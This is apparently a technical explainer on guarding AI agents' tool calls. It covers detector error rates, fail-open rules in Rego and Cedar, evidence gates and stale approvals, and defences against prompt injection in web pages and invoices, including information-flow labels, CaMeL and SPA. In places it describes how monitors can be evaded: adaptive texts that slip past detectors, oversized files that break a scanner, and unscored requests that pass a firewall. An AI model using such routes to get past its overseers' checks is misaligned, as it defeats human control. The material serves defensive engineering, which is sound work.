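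The practical alternative is to run the detector on known leaks, taken from past incidents or written for the test. If it catches 95 of 100, the detection rate for leaks of that kind is probably between 89% and 98%. The rate may be much lower for kinds nobody thought to include. The false-positive rate is easier to measure, since harmless calls are plentiful. The operator should not report error rates from the same calls used to choose the threshold, because the threshold will fit those calls better than new ones.

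### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An operator may also want to know how common something is, for example what share of outside emails contain personal data. Counting the judge's "yes" answers gives a biased figure. If the true share is $\pi$, the judge is expected to report

$$q = d\pi + f(1-\pi),$$

which the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical tests, solves for the true share:

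$$\pi = \frac{q - f}{d - f}.$$

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied this correction to a model that judged whether two items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On labelled pairs, the model found 61 of 70 similar ones and wrongly marked 3 of 94 others as similar, so $d = 0.871$ and $f = 0.032$. At those rates, a reported share of 10% corrects to 8.1%, and a reported 50% corrects to 56%. Because the two error rates are estimates, the study redrew them along with the papers 10,000 times to compute its confidence intervals.

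*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the correction for language-model judges in general. In its simulations with 1,000 judged cases and 200 labelled ones, the corrected 95% interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, while the interval around the raw count almost never did.

But the labels alone might give a better estimate. Lee and colleagues compared the corrected estimate with the share of true cases in the labelled sample. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbot answers, none of the seven judges they tested gave a more precise estimate than the labels alone. By their formula, a judge that is right 95% of the time on both true and false cases improves on the labels only if the actual share of true cases is between about 6% and 94%, and leaks are far rarer than 6%.

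The first example shows why rare events are a problem. The detector raised alarms on 1.094% of calls, and the correction gives $(0.01094 - 0.01)/0.94$, or 0.1%, which is the true rate. If the operator had measured the false-positive rate as 0.9% instead of 1%, the result would be twice as high. At 1.1% it would be negative. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates for one catalogue fell below zero because the specificity (the complement of the false-positive rate) was estimated from three labels. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the judge reported none, so no correction to the judge's results could recover them.

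*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that when the denominator $d - f$ is small, any mistake in the error rates grows in proportion to $1/(d-f)$. Fiedler had judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, Gemma 4 31B, $d - f$ was 0.53 on one model's answers and 0.18 on the other's. Using one set of error rates for both models can reverse a comparison, and in one subject it produced a confident result in favour of the worse model.

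Fiedler found another method, PPI++, more robust. It starts from the share of true cases in the labelled sample and uses the judge's answers only to adjust that share. Lee and colleagues object that estimators of this kind become biased when true cases are more or less common in the labelled sample than in current traffic. PPI++ is safer if an operator labels a fresh random sample of current calls. If the labelled set is old or was built to include many leaks, Rogan–Gladen is better, provided the judge's error rates haven't changed. Both methods correct only the total and can't show which emails the judge got wrong.

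### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control chooses a threshold that keeps an average loss below a limit set in advance. Suppose an operator has $n$ known leaks and wants to miss at most a share $\alpha$ of future ones. Starting from a high threshold, the operator lowers it until the number of missed leaks $k$ satisfies

$$\frac{k + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha.$$

With 100 leaks and a 5% limit, the threshold must be low enough to miss at most four. With 19 leaks it can't miss any, and with fewer than 19 no threshold qualifies. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the worst possible result on the next leak.

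*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the theorem behind the method with three conditions. The new case and the labelled ones must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all come at random from the same traffic. The loss must have an upper bound, and it must never rise as the rule becomes stricter. The method doesn't require calibrated scores or a particular kind of detector.

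The guarantee holds on average over possible labelled samples and future leaks. It does not cover a particular email or type of leak, so a detector could meet the 5% limit overall and still miss every leak in Telugu. It also does not limit false alarms. A poor detector may need a threshold so low that the rule blocks nearly everything.

Missed leaks satisfy the third condition if the rule denies whatever it flags, because lowering the threshold can only catch more of them. This no longer holds if flagged actions go to a reviewer who tires. In Turan's simulation, escalating more actions eventually let more danger through. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that with non-monotonic losses like this, the actual risk can exceed the limit by almost as much as the bound on the loss allows. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to stable procedures, roughly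 those whose result depends little on any single labelled case.

An agent can cause a similar difficulty by rewriting a blocked email and trying again, because a stricter rule then changes which emails arrive. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) studies the related problem of directly controlling which actions an agent chooses, where more caution doesn't always reduce the expected loss either.

### Drift

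Error rates and thresholds can go out of date when the detector changes, and also when it stays the same.

A new model or prompt needs a new threshold. When Turan scored the same 125 actions with two Claude models, the cheapest policy with Haiku was to escalate everything, while with Sonnet, actions scoring below 10 out of 100 could safely go through without escalation.

If only the base rate changes, more survives. Leaks and harmless emails each look as they did before, so $d$ and $f$ still hold, but precision and calibration do not. Elkan gives a formula for updating a probability $p$ when the base rate moves from $\pi$ to $\pi'$. In terms of odds, it is

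$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose staff training cuts leaks from 1% of outside emails to 0.1%. The chance that an email in the top band of the calibration table is a leak then falls from 36% to 5.3%. With a reviewer who misses 5% of leaks, the verdict with the lowest expected loss changes from "deny" to "escalate", although the email's score is the same.

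The formula fails if the emails change. For example, if the agents start sending invoices, the new harmless emails will contain many account numbers, and the false-positive rate may rise. Fiedler's results on biology questions suggest that replacing the agent's model can have the same effect even if the judge is unchanged, because the judge is now scoring a different model's writing.

The share of calls that raise an alarm is easy to monitor but hard to interpret. If it doubles from 1.1% to 2.2%, the false-positive rate may have doubled, or leaks may have become about twelve times as common. If it drops to zero, the leaks may have stopped, or the detector may have stopped working. To find the cause, an operator can rerun the detector on a stored set of labelled calls and label a fresh sample of recent ones. If the result on the stored set differs from before, the detector has changed. If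 that result is the same but the fresh sample shows more errors, the traffic has changed, and the operator needs to add new cases to the stored set before using it to choose another threshold.

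## Missing, failed and outdated evidence

The absence of an alarm is just as ambiguous for a single email. If a rule receives no finding of personal data in the participants' list, there are four possible reasons, and each needs a different response.

| What happened | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The detector found nothing | The classifier read every sheet and returned 0.03 | Trust the result as far as the detection rate justifies |
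| The detector did not run | Nobody listed the classifier for this tool | Correct the configuration, since a retry won't help |
| The detector failed or timed out | The service was down, or the file had a password | Retry once, then ask a person |
| The detector read an earlier version | A colleague added the dietary column after the scan | Scan the file again |

Ordinary programming habits hide these differences. In Python, `result.get("findings", [])` returns an empty list both when the service found nothing and when it replied with an error message. The file hash already identifies the fourth case, but the evidence record needs a status field with values such as "completed", "not run" and "failed" to distinguish the first three.

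### An email rule that fails open

A check fails open if it lets an action go ahead when it cannot finish, and fails closed if it blocks the action. Some operators choose to fail open, but a rule can also do it by accident:

```
# Illustration: fails open
package email_agent
import rego.v1

default verdict := {"decision": "allow"}

verdict := {"decision": "deny", "reason": "personal_data"} if {
  not endswith(input.policy_target.value.to, "@company.example")
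  input.annotations.personal_data.score >= 0.5
}
```

In Rego, a reference to a missing value is undefined. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* shows that querying a set for an absent member returns "undefined decision" rather than "false". If the classifier did not run, the score in this rule is undefined, so the comparison is undefined too. The deny rule doesn't fire, and the default allows the email without raising an error.

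Styra's *Rego Keyword* recommends the `default` keyword for missing fields, so that an `allow` rule returns false instead of undefined. That works because "not allowed" is the cautious answer. With a deny rule, `default deny := false` would turn a missing score into permission. The repair is to make "allow" the verdict that needs evidence:

```
# Illustration: repaired
package email_agent
import rego.v1

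default verdict := {"decision": "escalate",
                    "reason": "no_usable_finding"}

finding := f if {
  f := input.annotations.personal_data
  f.status == "completed"
  f.file_hash == input.snapshot.attachment_hash
  is_number(f.score)
}

verdict := {"decision": "allow"} if {
  endswith(input.policy_target.value.to, "@company.example")
} else := {"decision": "deny", "reason": "personal_data"} if {
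  finding.score >= 0.5
} else := {"decision": "allow"} if {
  finding.score < 0.5
}
```

Now `finding` exists only if the classifier finished, read this version of the file and returned a number. Otherwise neither comparison can succeed, and the email goes to a person.

A cautious default doesn't help if the condition uses `not`. In Rego, `not input.annotations.personal_data.found` is true when the field is false and also when it is missing, so an allow rule with that condition fails open whatever the default is. Code that fills in missing values can also fail open, as in Microsoft's bank example, which treats a customer record without a risk tier as "standard".

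### Cedar, XACML and Agent OS

If a policy tries to read a missing value, Cedar treats this as an error and ignores that policy when deciding the request. Cedar's documentation lists this rule alongside two that AgentCore also follows, which are that requests are denied by default and that `forbid` overrides `permit`. According to a comment in Cedar's source code, the developers debated other ways of handling errors but have built only this one.

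Skipping a broken `permit` is safe because it removes a reason to allow the request. Skipping a broken `forbid` removes a reason to deny it. Suppose the host supplies the classifier's score as a whole number from 0 to 100:

```
// Illustration: fails open
permit (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource)
when { context.personal_data_score >= 50 };
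```

Without a score, the `forbid` raises an error, Cedar skips it, and the `permit` lets the email through. The blog One Cloud Please describes two repairs. One is to test for the field with `has`:

```
// Illustration: repaired
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource)
unless {
  context has personal_data_score &&
  context.personal_data_score < 50
};
```

This version forbids the email unless there is a score and it is low. Alternatively, the host can refuse to act on an "allow" if Cedar's diagnostics list any policies that raised errors. This also covers rules whose authors forgot to use `has`, but one faulty policy can then block unrelated calls.

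Products built on Cedar may be stricter, as AgentCore apparently was with the unresolved path in Jinno's test.

XACML's Indeterminate result lets the enforcement point distinguish a failed evaluation from a refusal or a request that no rule covers. Someone still has to decide how the enforcement point handles that result. If it blocks only on "Deny", it will allow requests whose evaluation failed.

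An engine can fail closed on errors and still let a call through when a field is missing. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification for another engine in the Agent Governance Toolkit, requires a denial after any unhandled exception and warns operators never to change this. But a missing field makes a condition false instead of raising an exception, and if no rule matches, the default action is "allow". A deny rule that depends on a score therefore fails open when the score is missing, and this is the behavior the draft specifies.

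The draft also seems inconsistent about outages. If every external policy service returns an error, one clause requires the engine to apply the default action, while another requires a denial for errors in communicating with those services. An operator can avoid both problems by setting the default to "deny", but must then write a rule for everything the agent is allowed to do.

### Cloudflare's score of 100

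A special number that stands for a missing score can be harder to notice than a missing field. According to Cloudflare's *cf.llm.prompt.injection_score*, scores run from 1 to 99, and a low score, such as one below 20, means the prompt is probably an injection. A score of 100 means Cloudflare did not score the request.

When unscored requests are recorded as 100, the safest score, a firewall rule that blocks scores below 20 lets them all through. The rule raises no error because 100 is a valid score to compare. Unscored requests can also inflate averages on dashboards. If half of the requests go unscored and the rest average 80, the overall average rises to 90, and traffic seems to have become safer.

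The fix is to check first for a score of 100, which marks an unscored request. On an address that receives only prompts, an unscored request suggests a fault, and the operator might block it or send it to a second detector. On an address that also serves images and login pages, many requests contain no prompt to score, so blocking all unscored requests would break the site. The score is 100 in both cases, so the rule also needs the request's address or type.

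### Failing closed when a detector is down

According to Microsoft, any runtime failure in the Agent Control Specification produces a "deny" with a reason code that begins `runtime_error:`. Policies may not use that prefix, so an auditor can separate these denials from the ones a rule produced. The runtime applies no transform after a failure, so a half-redacted file doesn't go out. It also logs failed annotators and failed policies as separate events. In its announcement of the format, Microsoft includes failures in processing evidence among the failures handled this way.

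This protection works only if the failure reaches the runtime. The host's dispatchers can report failures through reserved reasons, as Agent Governance Toolkit's *agent_control_specification_core* documents. But if a dispatcher catches a timeout and returns an empty object, the runtime stores that object as the classifier's finding, and the first Rego rule above allows the email. The rule also allows the email if nobody listed the classifier for that intervention point. The repaired rule is still necessary even when the runtime fails closed.

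It also blocks email during outages. If the classifier's service is available 99.5% of the time, it is down for 3.6 hours in a 30-day month, and during those hours the agent can't send any email that needs the check. If the check also depends on a judge and an injection detector with the same availability, and the outages never overlap, the total is 10.8 hours. In the illustrative manifest, the annotators run before the policy on every email, so a failed classifier would presumably also stop mail to colleagues, which the rule allows whatever the classifier finds.

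An operator can avoid this by having the dispatcher return `"status": "failed"` as an ordinary finding. The repaired rule then lets internal mail through and sends outside mail to a person. But safety during an outage now depends on every rule's author checking the status, rather than on the runtime.

The best response also depends on the kind of call. With the detector down, the operator knows only the base rate of leaks among outside emails, which was 1% in the previous section's example. At the costs used there, allowing such an email costs 2 on average, denying it costs 0.99, and having a reliable person review it costs 0.2. Review has the lowest average cost, but the queue grows from 1,000 emails to all 10,000. If the reviewer misses 40% of leaks, review costs 1.0, about the same as denial. Since most emails can wait an hour, the real cost of a temporary denial is probably lower than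 0.99. For a call that can hardly do harm, such as looking up a meeting room, the base rate is close to zero and failing open is reasonable.

Failing open also gives an attacker a reason to break the detector, for example by sending a file too large for it to scan. An outage rate measured in normal use doesn't account for these deliberate failures.

### VeriWeave Govern's evidence gate

Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, build the repaired rule's principle into the policy engine itself. Each rule has a verdict of allow, review or deny, and can list the types of evidence it requires, such as an approved change ticket. Let $Q$ be the set of rules that match a proposed action, and let $G$ be 1 if all the required evidence is there and acceptable, and 0 otherwise. The decision is

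$$D = \begin{cases} \text{deny} & \text{if } Q \text{ contains a deny rule,} \\ \text{review} & \text{if not, but } Q \text{ contains a review rule, } G = 0 \text{ or } Q = \emptyset, \\ \text{allow} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a rule allows outside emails but requires a current scan of the attachment. If the scan is missing or out of date, a person reviews the email. Other documents can't replace the scan, because the gate checks each required type separately. If the agent proposes to upload the list to a file-sharing site that no rule mentions, $Q$ is empty and the upload also goes to a person. A matching deny rule blocks the action regardless of rule order or how complete the evidence is. Some actions, such as changes to a live system, go to review even with complete and valid evidence, because a test report can't show that a responsible person has accepted the change.

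The gate is less deterministic than it appears from the formula, because a small trained model scores each piece of evidence on features such as its source's authority, its signature, whether it is current and whether it contradicts other evidence. The gate accepts items that score at least 0.76. The model ranked synthetic evidence well, but its expected calibration error was 0.225, so Mohsenzadegan and colleagues use the score only as a cut-off. The model's judgment therefore determines which evidence counts, and only the steps after it are fixed logic.

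Mohsenzadegan and colleagues show that removing a required item can't turn another verdict into "allow", provided no deny rule matches. This protects against an agent that leaves out a required document, but not against one that leaves out evidence against the action. If two documents contradict each other and the agent submits only the favourable one, the contradiction can't be detected. A deny rule for secret data also can't match if nobody has recorded that the data is secret. For this reason, the scan in the example has to be a required item, since a rule that only responds to bad findings wouldn't match if the scan never ran.

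The main test, GovernBench, consists of 60,000 synthetic cases, including stale, forged and contradictory evidence. VeriWeave gave the right verdict in 98.9% of them and never wrongly allowed an action. But the benchmark's answers follow the same logic as the system, as Mohsenzadegan and colleagues acknowledge, so the more informative results come from removing one control at a time:

| Control removed | Correct verdicts | Wrongly allowed, all cases | Successful attacks |
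|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Evidence gate | 71.3% | 28.7% | 57.2% |
| Deny precedence | 76.8% | 21.2% | 0% |
| Review of unknown actions | 86.0% | 12.8% | 14.3% |
| Human review rules | 90.0% | 8.9% | 0% |
| Choice of policy version by date | 91.6% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Contradiction check | 98.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The sizes depend on how many cases of each kind the generator produced, so a real company can't use them to rank its controls. Without the evidence gate, every remaining error is a wrong "allow", so the full system's 1.1% of errors probably came from the gate rejecting good evidence.

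### The 150-case validation

A second test compared VeriWeave with human judgment. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues wrote 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law, 50 each in public administration, company IT, and data and AI governance. They froze every system's predictions, and then two annotators labelled each case separately without seeing the predictions. The annotators agreed on all 150 cases, labelling 80 allow, 20 review and 50 deny.

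| System | Agreed with the annotators | Wrongly allowed | Sent to review, annotators allowed | Sent to review, annotators denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriWeave | 120 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Open Policy Agent | 120 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Cedar | 120 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B (language model) | 146 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The three rule engines ran equivalent versions of one policy and produced identical results. Their 30 errors are the cases that the development team had originally labelled "review" and the annotators labelled "allow". The engines correctly applied a policy that was stricter than the annotators' labels, so this test measured the policy rather than the engines. In practice, the policy would have delayed 30 of the 80 actions that could have gone ahead (37.5%) until a person reviewed them.

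The language model matched the annotators more closely and also made no wrong approvals. But only 70 cases called for review or denial, so the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as about 4%. Each system ran on tidy, constructed scenarios, and perfect agreement between the two annotators suggests that the cases were fairly clear. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues conclude that the policy should become more specific, so that more harmless cases pass without weakening the gate. They also recommend tracking how many cases go to review needlessly, because overloaded staff may bypass the check.

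VeriWeave can also recompute a decision after changing one input. In its example, an allowed action changes to "review" if its supporting evidence is removed, and to "deny" if secret data would go to an outside address. In any engine, the same technique finds rules that fail open. An operator can take stored calls that a rule denied, delete one evidence field at a time, and check whether the rule now allows any of them. Deleting the score would expose the faulty Rego rule.

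### Approvals that no longer match the case

Evidence can also be complete and correct when a rule checks it, yet wrong by the time the tool runs. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without a senior colleague. The agent approves a claim for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval is genuine and was right when the agent gave it, but the loss is now above the agent's limit. A rule that tests only whether an approval exists would still release the payment.

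Their remedy separates the approval, which is a recorded decision, from the allowance, which is permission to carry out the action now. When the controller grants an allowance, it stores the decision's read set: every fact, threshold and policy version the decision relied on. New events go into an ordered log. If $S$ is the read set and $C_j$ the set of items that event $j$ changes, an allowance granted after event $i$ is still valid after event $k$ only if

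$$S \cap (C_{i+1} \cup \dots \cup C_k) = \emptyset.$$

The revised estimate changes an item in $S$, so the allowance lapses and the claim goes to a senior colleague. If a later correction returns the loss to $4,800, the old allowance stays invalid and the controller must decide again. The controller makes a final check immediately before the tool runs, and the log must not accept a relevant event between that check and the call.

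The participants' email has the same problem if a colleague adds the dietary column after a person approves the list but before the agent sends the file. The approval's read set should include the file's hash so that the final check can detect the change. A colleague could still save a change between that check and the moment the mail tool opens the file. The host can keep such a change out of the email by reading the file once and passing the same copy to the classifier, the reviewer and the mail tool.

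Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 hand-written cases without a live agent. In 15 of them, a later event invalidated an approval. A comparison system that never rechecked its approvals let all 15 actions through. The new controller stopped 14 and arranged to reverse the other. In that case, circumstances changed after the action was validly dispatched but before it took full effect. Escalations to a person rose from 5 to 14 of the 43 proposed actions. The controller also held up one harmless case, in which the amount changed but stayed within the same approval limit.

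Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is weak by design. A simple rule that compared the current amount with $5,000 just before payment would also have caught the revised estimate. The read set adds a record of which facts the approver relied on, which matters when no threshold captures the change. In their second example, a senior underwriter approves an insurance policy after reviewing three exceptions to the guidelines, and an inspector then reports a fourth. The approval is still on file and the underwriter still has the authority, but nobody has considered the fourth exception.

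The read set is hard to choose. If any change to the case cancels the allowance, people have to approve the same thing repeatedly. In five test cases with 10 to 20 irrelevant events each, cancelling on any change removed five valid allowances, while a read set limited to relevant facts removed none. But Bhadane and colleagues wrote both the cases and the lists of relevant facts. In a real company, somebody may leave out a fact that matters, and when that fact changes, the controller will treat the outdated approval as current. The same happens when a change hasn't yet reached the log. For example, if the venue phones to say that its mailbox has been hacked, the allowance to send the list stays valid until someone enters the call in the log.

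## Evidence drawn from text an attacker can write

An attacker who hacks the venue's mailbox may also be able to edit its website. An injection detector and perhaps a judge will read the site, so part of their input could come from someone who wants a particular answer.

Error rates measured on a fixed set of texts are a poor guide to this situation. A detection rate is an average,

$$d = \sum_t p(t)\,a(t),$$

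where $t$ runs over the attacks in a test set, $p(t)$ is each attack's share of the set, and $a(t)$ is the chance that it raises an alarm. A real attacker doesn't draw at random from the test set, but looks for a text with a low $a(t)$ and then uses it every time. Suppose a detector catches 95 of 100 test attacks and always misses the other five. Against someone who has found one of those five, its detection rate is zero.

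Tests in which attackers adapt to the defence have found such detectors much weaker than fixed benchmarks suggest. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) treats them as heuristics that guarantee nothing. Conformal risk control doesn't help, because a text chosen to get past the detector isn't exchangeable with the labelled ones. The measured false-positive rate is more reliable, since people who write ordinary emails aren't trying to trigger the detector, though an attacker might trigger it on purpose to wear out the reviewers.

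A better detector makes it harder for an attacker to find text that fools it. An operator can also design the system so that fooling the detector or judge does less damage.

### A closed set of answers

A judge that can only answer "yes", "no" or "cannot tell" can't pass an attacker's address or instructions on to the rule. An answer from a list of $k$ values carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits, or about 1.6 bits for three values. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* recommends constrained decoding, in which software restricts a model's output to a permitted format, because it leaves attackers "little elbow room".

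A closed set of answers keeps the attacker's text out of the rule, but it doesn't make the chosen answer more likely to be true. The attacker may need to change only one answer. If the venue's page misleads ActGov's model into recording the address as "follows from the context" instead of "injected content", the rule receives a valid value and may allow the email.

### A judge that never reads the page

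The host can also show the judge only the user's request and the proposed call, without the untrusted text. Li and colleagues' ToolFence similarly withholds untrusted text when it turns the request into permissions. The model that writes the permissions sees the request and a list of tools that the operator has reviewed, but not the descriptions that outside suppliers write for their own tools, because these can also contain an injection.

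The proposed call may still contain text the attacker wrote. If the agent has copied a sentence from the venue's page into the email's body, a judge that reads the whole call reads that sentence too. The host can withhold free-text arguments from the judge, but then the judge can't detect content in the body that the user never asked for.

The judge also loses information it sometimes needs. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to log in to a website. The site sends a code to the user's mailbox and tells the agent to fetch it. The agent has to open the mailbox to log in, but only the website's text explains why. A judge that sees just the request and the call cannot tell this from an attempt to read the user's mail.

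### Where an argument came from

Li and colleagues' ToolFence deals with part of this problem by using origin labels, which code computes by comparing strings. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a stated amount to the recipient named in a particular bill. ToolFence can require the account number to come from that bill. If the agent instead takes a different account number from a message elsewhere, the monitor blocks the payment, even though the tool and the amount are right. A filter that checks only which tool the agent uses would allow the payment.

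Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe an invoice that contains an attacker's account number. An agent that does exactly what the user asked will pay the attacker, so the invoice needs no hidden instruction that an injection detector could detect. A check on where the number came from would also pass, because the number comes from the source the user named, but the check doesn't establish whose account it is.

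Li and colleagues used 285 unauthorised calls to measure how much each of their checks adds. Checking only the tool let 254 of them through. Also checking the argument's source stopped 23 more, checking the stage of the task stopped another 113, and limiting the number of uses stopped a further 113. The last two figures probably reflect the makeup of the test set, because the researchers had added wrong-stage calls and repeated calls to it.

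Comparing strings also works only if the agent copies a value unchanged. When the agent rewrites or combines values, a model has to judge where the result came from, as in ActGov, and that model may be reading the attacker's text.

### Evidence that may only restrict

Zhang and colleagues apply a stricter principle when they draft ActGov's rules. Their instructions to the drafting model state that evidence from past attacks "may only remove, deny, escalate, or constrain authority". An operator can extend this principle to findings made at run time. Rank the verdicts as allow = 0, escalate = 1 and deny = 2. Let $x$ be the recorded facts, $j$ the judged facts, and $b(x)$ the verdict that the operator would accept on the recorded facts alone. The rules $R$ must then satisfy

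$$R(x, j) \ge b(x) \quad \text{for every possible } j.$$

This is a monotonicity condition, because judged evidence can move the verdict in only one direction. An attacker who controls every judged fact can at best get $b(x)$. They can suppress an alarm or cause a needless denial, but they can't obtain a permission that the recorded facts don't support. MasDrift's rule has the same form, since $\max(\rho, \zeta)$ is never below $\zeta$, the permission that a model derived from the user's request.

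The repaired email rule from the previous section doesn't obviously pass this test. For an outside address, it escalates when there is no scan and allows when a scan gives a low score, so the low score seems to grant permission. Requiring a scan is still sensible. Whether the scan finished is a recorded fact, and only the score is judged. The operator therefore has to ask whether sending the email would be acceptable even if an attacker had chosen the score. For a venue in the supplier register, the answer may well be yes, in which case $b(x)$ is "allow" once the scan has finished and the score can only make the verdict stricter. For an address found on a web page, the answer is presumably no, and a low score shouldn't be enough to release the email.

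The condition also blocks legitimate work. Suppose the user writes "pay the electricity bill", and the payee's account number appears only in the bill, not in the request or the company's records. Then $b(x)$ is "escalate". A judge may read the bill and correctly conclude that it is genuine, but the condition doesn't let that conclusion release the payment, so a person still has to confirm it.

The number of confirmations depends on how often the payee is new. Once someone has confirmed the electricity company's account, the host can record it, and next month's bill needs no confirmation. An agent that books a different venue every week would need confirmation almost every time. ToolFence lets its judge add missing permissions, which carries more risk.

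A looser version of the condition leaves the agent more useful. It lets findings drawn from the user's own request grant permissions as well as restrict them, but findings drawn from text an attacker could have written may only restrict them. The host can apply this version only if it knows which texts influenced each finding.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control, which computer scientists developed in the 1970s, tracks this. According to Microsoft, the host labels each piece of data when the agent reads it, passes the labels on to anything the agent derives from that data, and checks them before each tool call. One label usually records integrity (whether an outsider could have written the data) and another records confidentiality (who may read it). When data is combined, the result gets the more restrictive label of each kind.

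For the participants' email, the labels might be:

| Data | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | trusted | private |
| participants.xlsx | trusted | private |
| The venue's web page | untrusted | public |
| Anything the agent writes after reading all three | untrusted | private |

Suppose the rule lets the agent send an email outside the company if nothing untrusted has influenced it or if it contains nothing private. The participants' email fails both tests, so it goes to a person for review. This happens whether the venue's page was clean or malicious, because the verdict doesn't depend on recognising an attack. If the employee had typed the address and the agent had never opened the page, the email would be labelled "trusted" and "private", and the agent could send it.

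A confidentiality label can also be a list of readers. In Microsoft's example, Alex's agent reads an email from Priya with unreleased sales figures and another from Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet. A reply based on both may go only to people who could read both:

$$\{\text{Alex}, \text{Priya}\} \cap \{\text{Alex}, \text{Marco}\} = \{\text{Alex}\}.$$

The agent therefore can't send the reply to Marco without asking Alex. No attacker is involved, and an injection detector would have found nothing.

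Such rules can still fail open when evidence is missing. Microsoft's sample rule for posting in a Teams channel fetches the channel's members and removes those who may already read the content. If nobody is left, it allows the post. An empty reply from the membership service would also leave nobody, so the rule would allow the post without checking anyone.

In the Agent Control Specification, the host lists the labels of everything that influenced a call in `snapshot.ifc.source_labels`. Besides a clearance, Microsoft lets the manifest give each tool `security_labels` of its own, and a verdict can return `result_labels` for the host to store with the data that the call produces. A rule for outside emails might use the source labels like this:

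```
# Illustration
package email_agent
import rego.v1

default verdict := {"decision": "escalate",
                    "reason": "label_flow"}

labels := input.snapshot.ifc.source_labels

verdict := {"decision": "allow"} if {
  count(labels) > 0
  every l in labels { l in {"trusted", "private", "public"} }
} else := {"decision": "allow"} if {
  count(labels) > 0
  every l in labels { l in {"trusted", "untrusted", "public"} }
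}
```

The first "allow" requires that nothing untrusted influenced the call, and the second requires that nothing private did. A missing list or an unknown label leads to "escalate". But if the host leaves the web page's labels out of an otherwise complete list, the rule will allow the email.

### CaMeL and the cost to usefulness

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that nobody can yet trace which inputs influenced which part of a language model's output, so the output has to carry the labels of every input. After an agent reads one untrusted web page, everything it does for the rest of the task counts as untrusted.

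CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, avoids this by using two models. As Girrens and Wang describe it, a privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a program to carry out the task. A quarantined model reads the web pages and emails but can't change the program. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and every tool has a policy that checks this record.

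For the participants' email, the program might find the list, fetch the venue's page, have the quarantined model extract an address, and send the list there. An injection on the page can't add a step to the program, but it can change the address the quarantined model returns. The sending tool's policy therefore has to specify whether an address from a web page is acceptable, and a strict policy will refuse it.

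Microsoft's FIDES uses a similar design but also lets the main model read an untrusted text, in which case the model's whole context is marked as untrusted. *SPA* adds labels that last from one request to the next, so an invoice stored on Monday is still untrusted when the agent pays it on Tuesday. Its planning model writes one complete plan per request and never receives the reason for a rejection, so it can't keep revising a bad plan until one passes.

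The table shows the drawbacks of these designs, as measured on AgentDojo. The "before" columns give results for *SPA* without its label checks or, for CaMeL, an agent with no defence.

| System and model | Clean tasks completed, before | Clean tasks completed, after | Attack success, before | Attack success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA, gpt-5.4-nano | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| SPA, tasks split over several requests | 62.5% | 35.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
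| CaMeL, Qwen3-max | 66.3% | 43.1% | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL, Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8% | 37.1% | 15.5% | 0.0% |

In *SPA*, fixing the plan in advance alone stopped all but four of 949 attacks. The label checks stopped those four but also rejected about half of all plans, usually because a plan passed a tool's output to a more sensitive tool. Girrens and Wang's test may understate the value of the labels, because it mostly used planted instructions, which a fixed plan stops anyway. It hardly tested forged account numbers, where the labels should matter most.

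The CaMeL figures come from Li and colleagues, who were presenting a competing system. They also found that CaMeL took about 13 times as long as an undefended agent, while ToolFence took 1.6 times as long. Zhang and colleagues' adapted version of CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's tasks, many of which depend on text the agent finds while working. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced FIDES, reports only a "modest loss in utility" on AgentDojo.

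Kolluri and colleagues argue that these comparisons are unfair because the undefended agent can act without anyone's approval, whereas many products ask a person before every consequential action. In their tests with o3-mini, an ordinary agent that followed this rule needed about 48 approvals over the AgentDojo tasks it completed. Adding labels and asking only when a call broke the label policy reduced this to 32, and FIDES needed 19. The ordinary agent completed 24% of tasks with no approvals, compared with 50% for FIDES and 59% for Prudentia, the researchers' own version, which tells the model about the labels so that it can plan around them.

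How much the labels interfere with the agent's work depends largely on whether the task needs the untrusted text. On WASP, a set of browser tasks, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded, while between 15% and 61% of attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent. But the users' tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to read what strangers had written. To pay a bill or find a venue's address, the agent does need such text, and the labels either stop it or bring in a person.

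### Who sets the labels and the exceptions

Information-flow control arguably only moves the judgement elsewhere, because someone still has to decide what counts as trusted. GitHub's server for agents labels text from public repositories "untrusted" and text from private ones "trusted". This needs no model, but it is crude, since a colleague may have pasted a stranger's message into a private repository. Similarly, the table above marks the participants' list as trusted because the file is on the company's own drive. But if the participants filled in a public registration form, outsiders wrote every cell in the "Notes" column.

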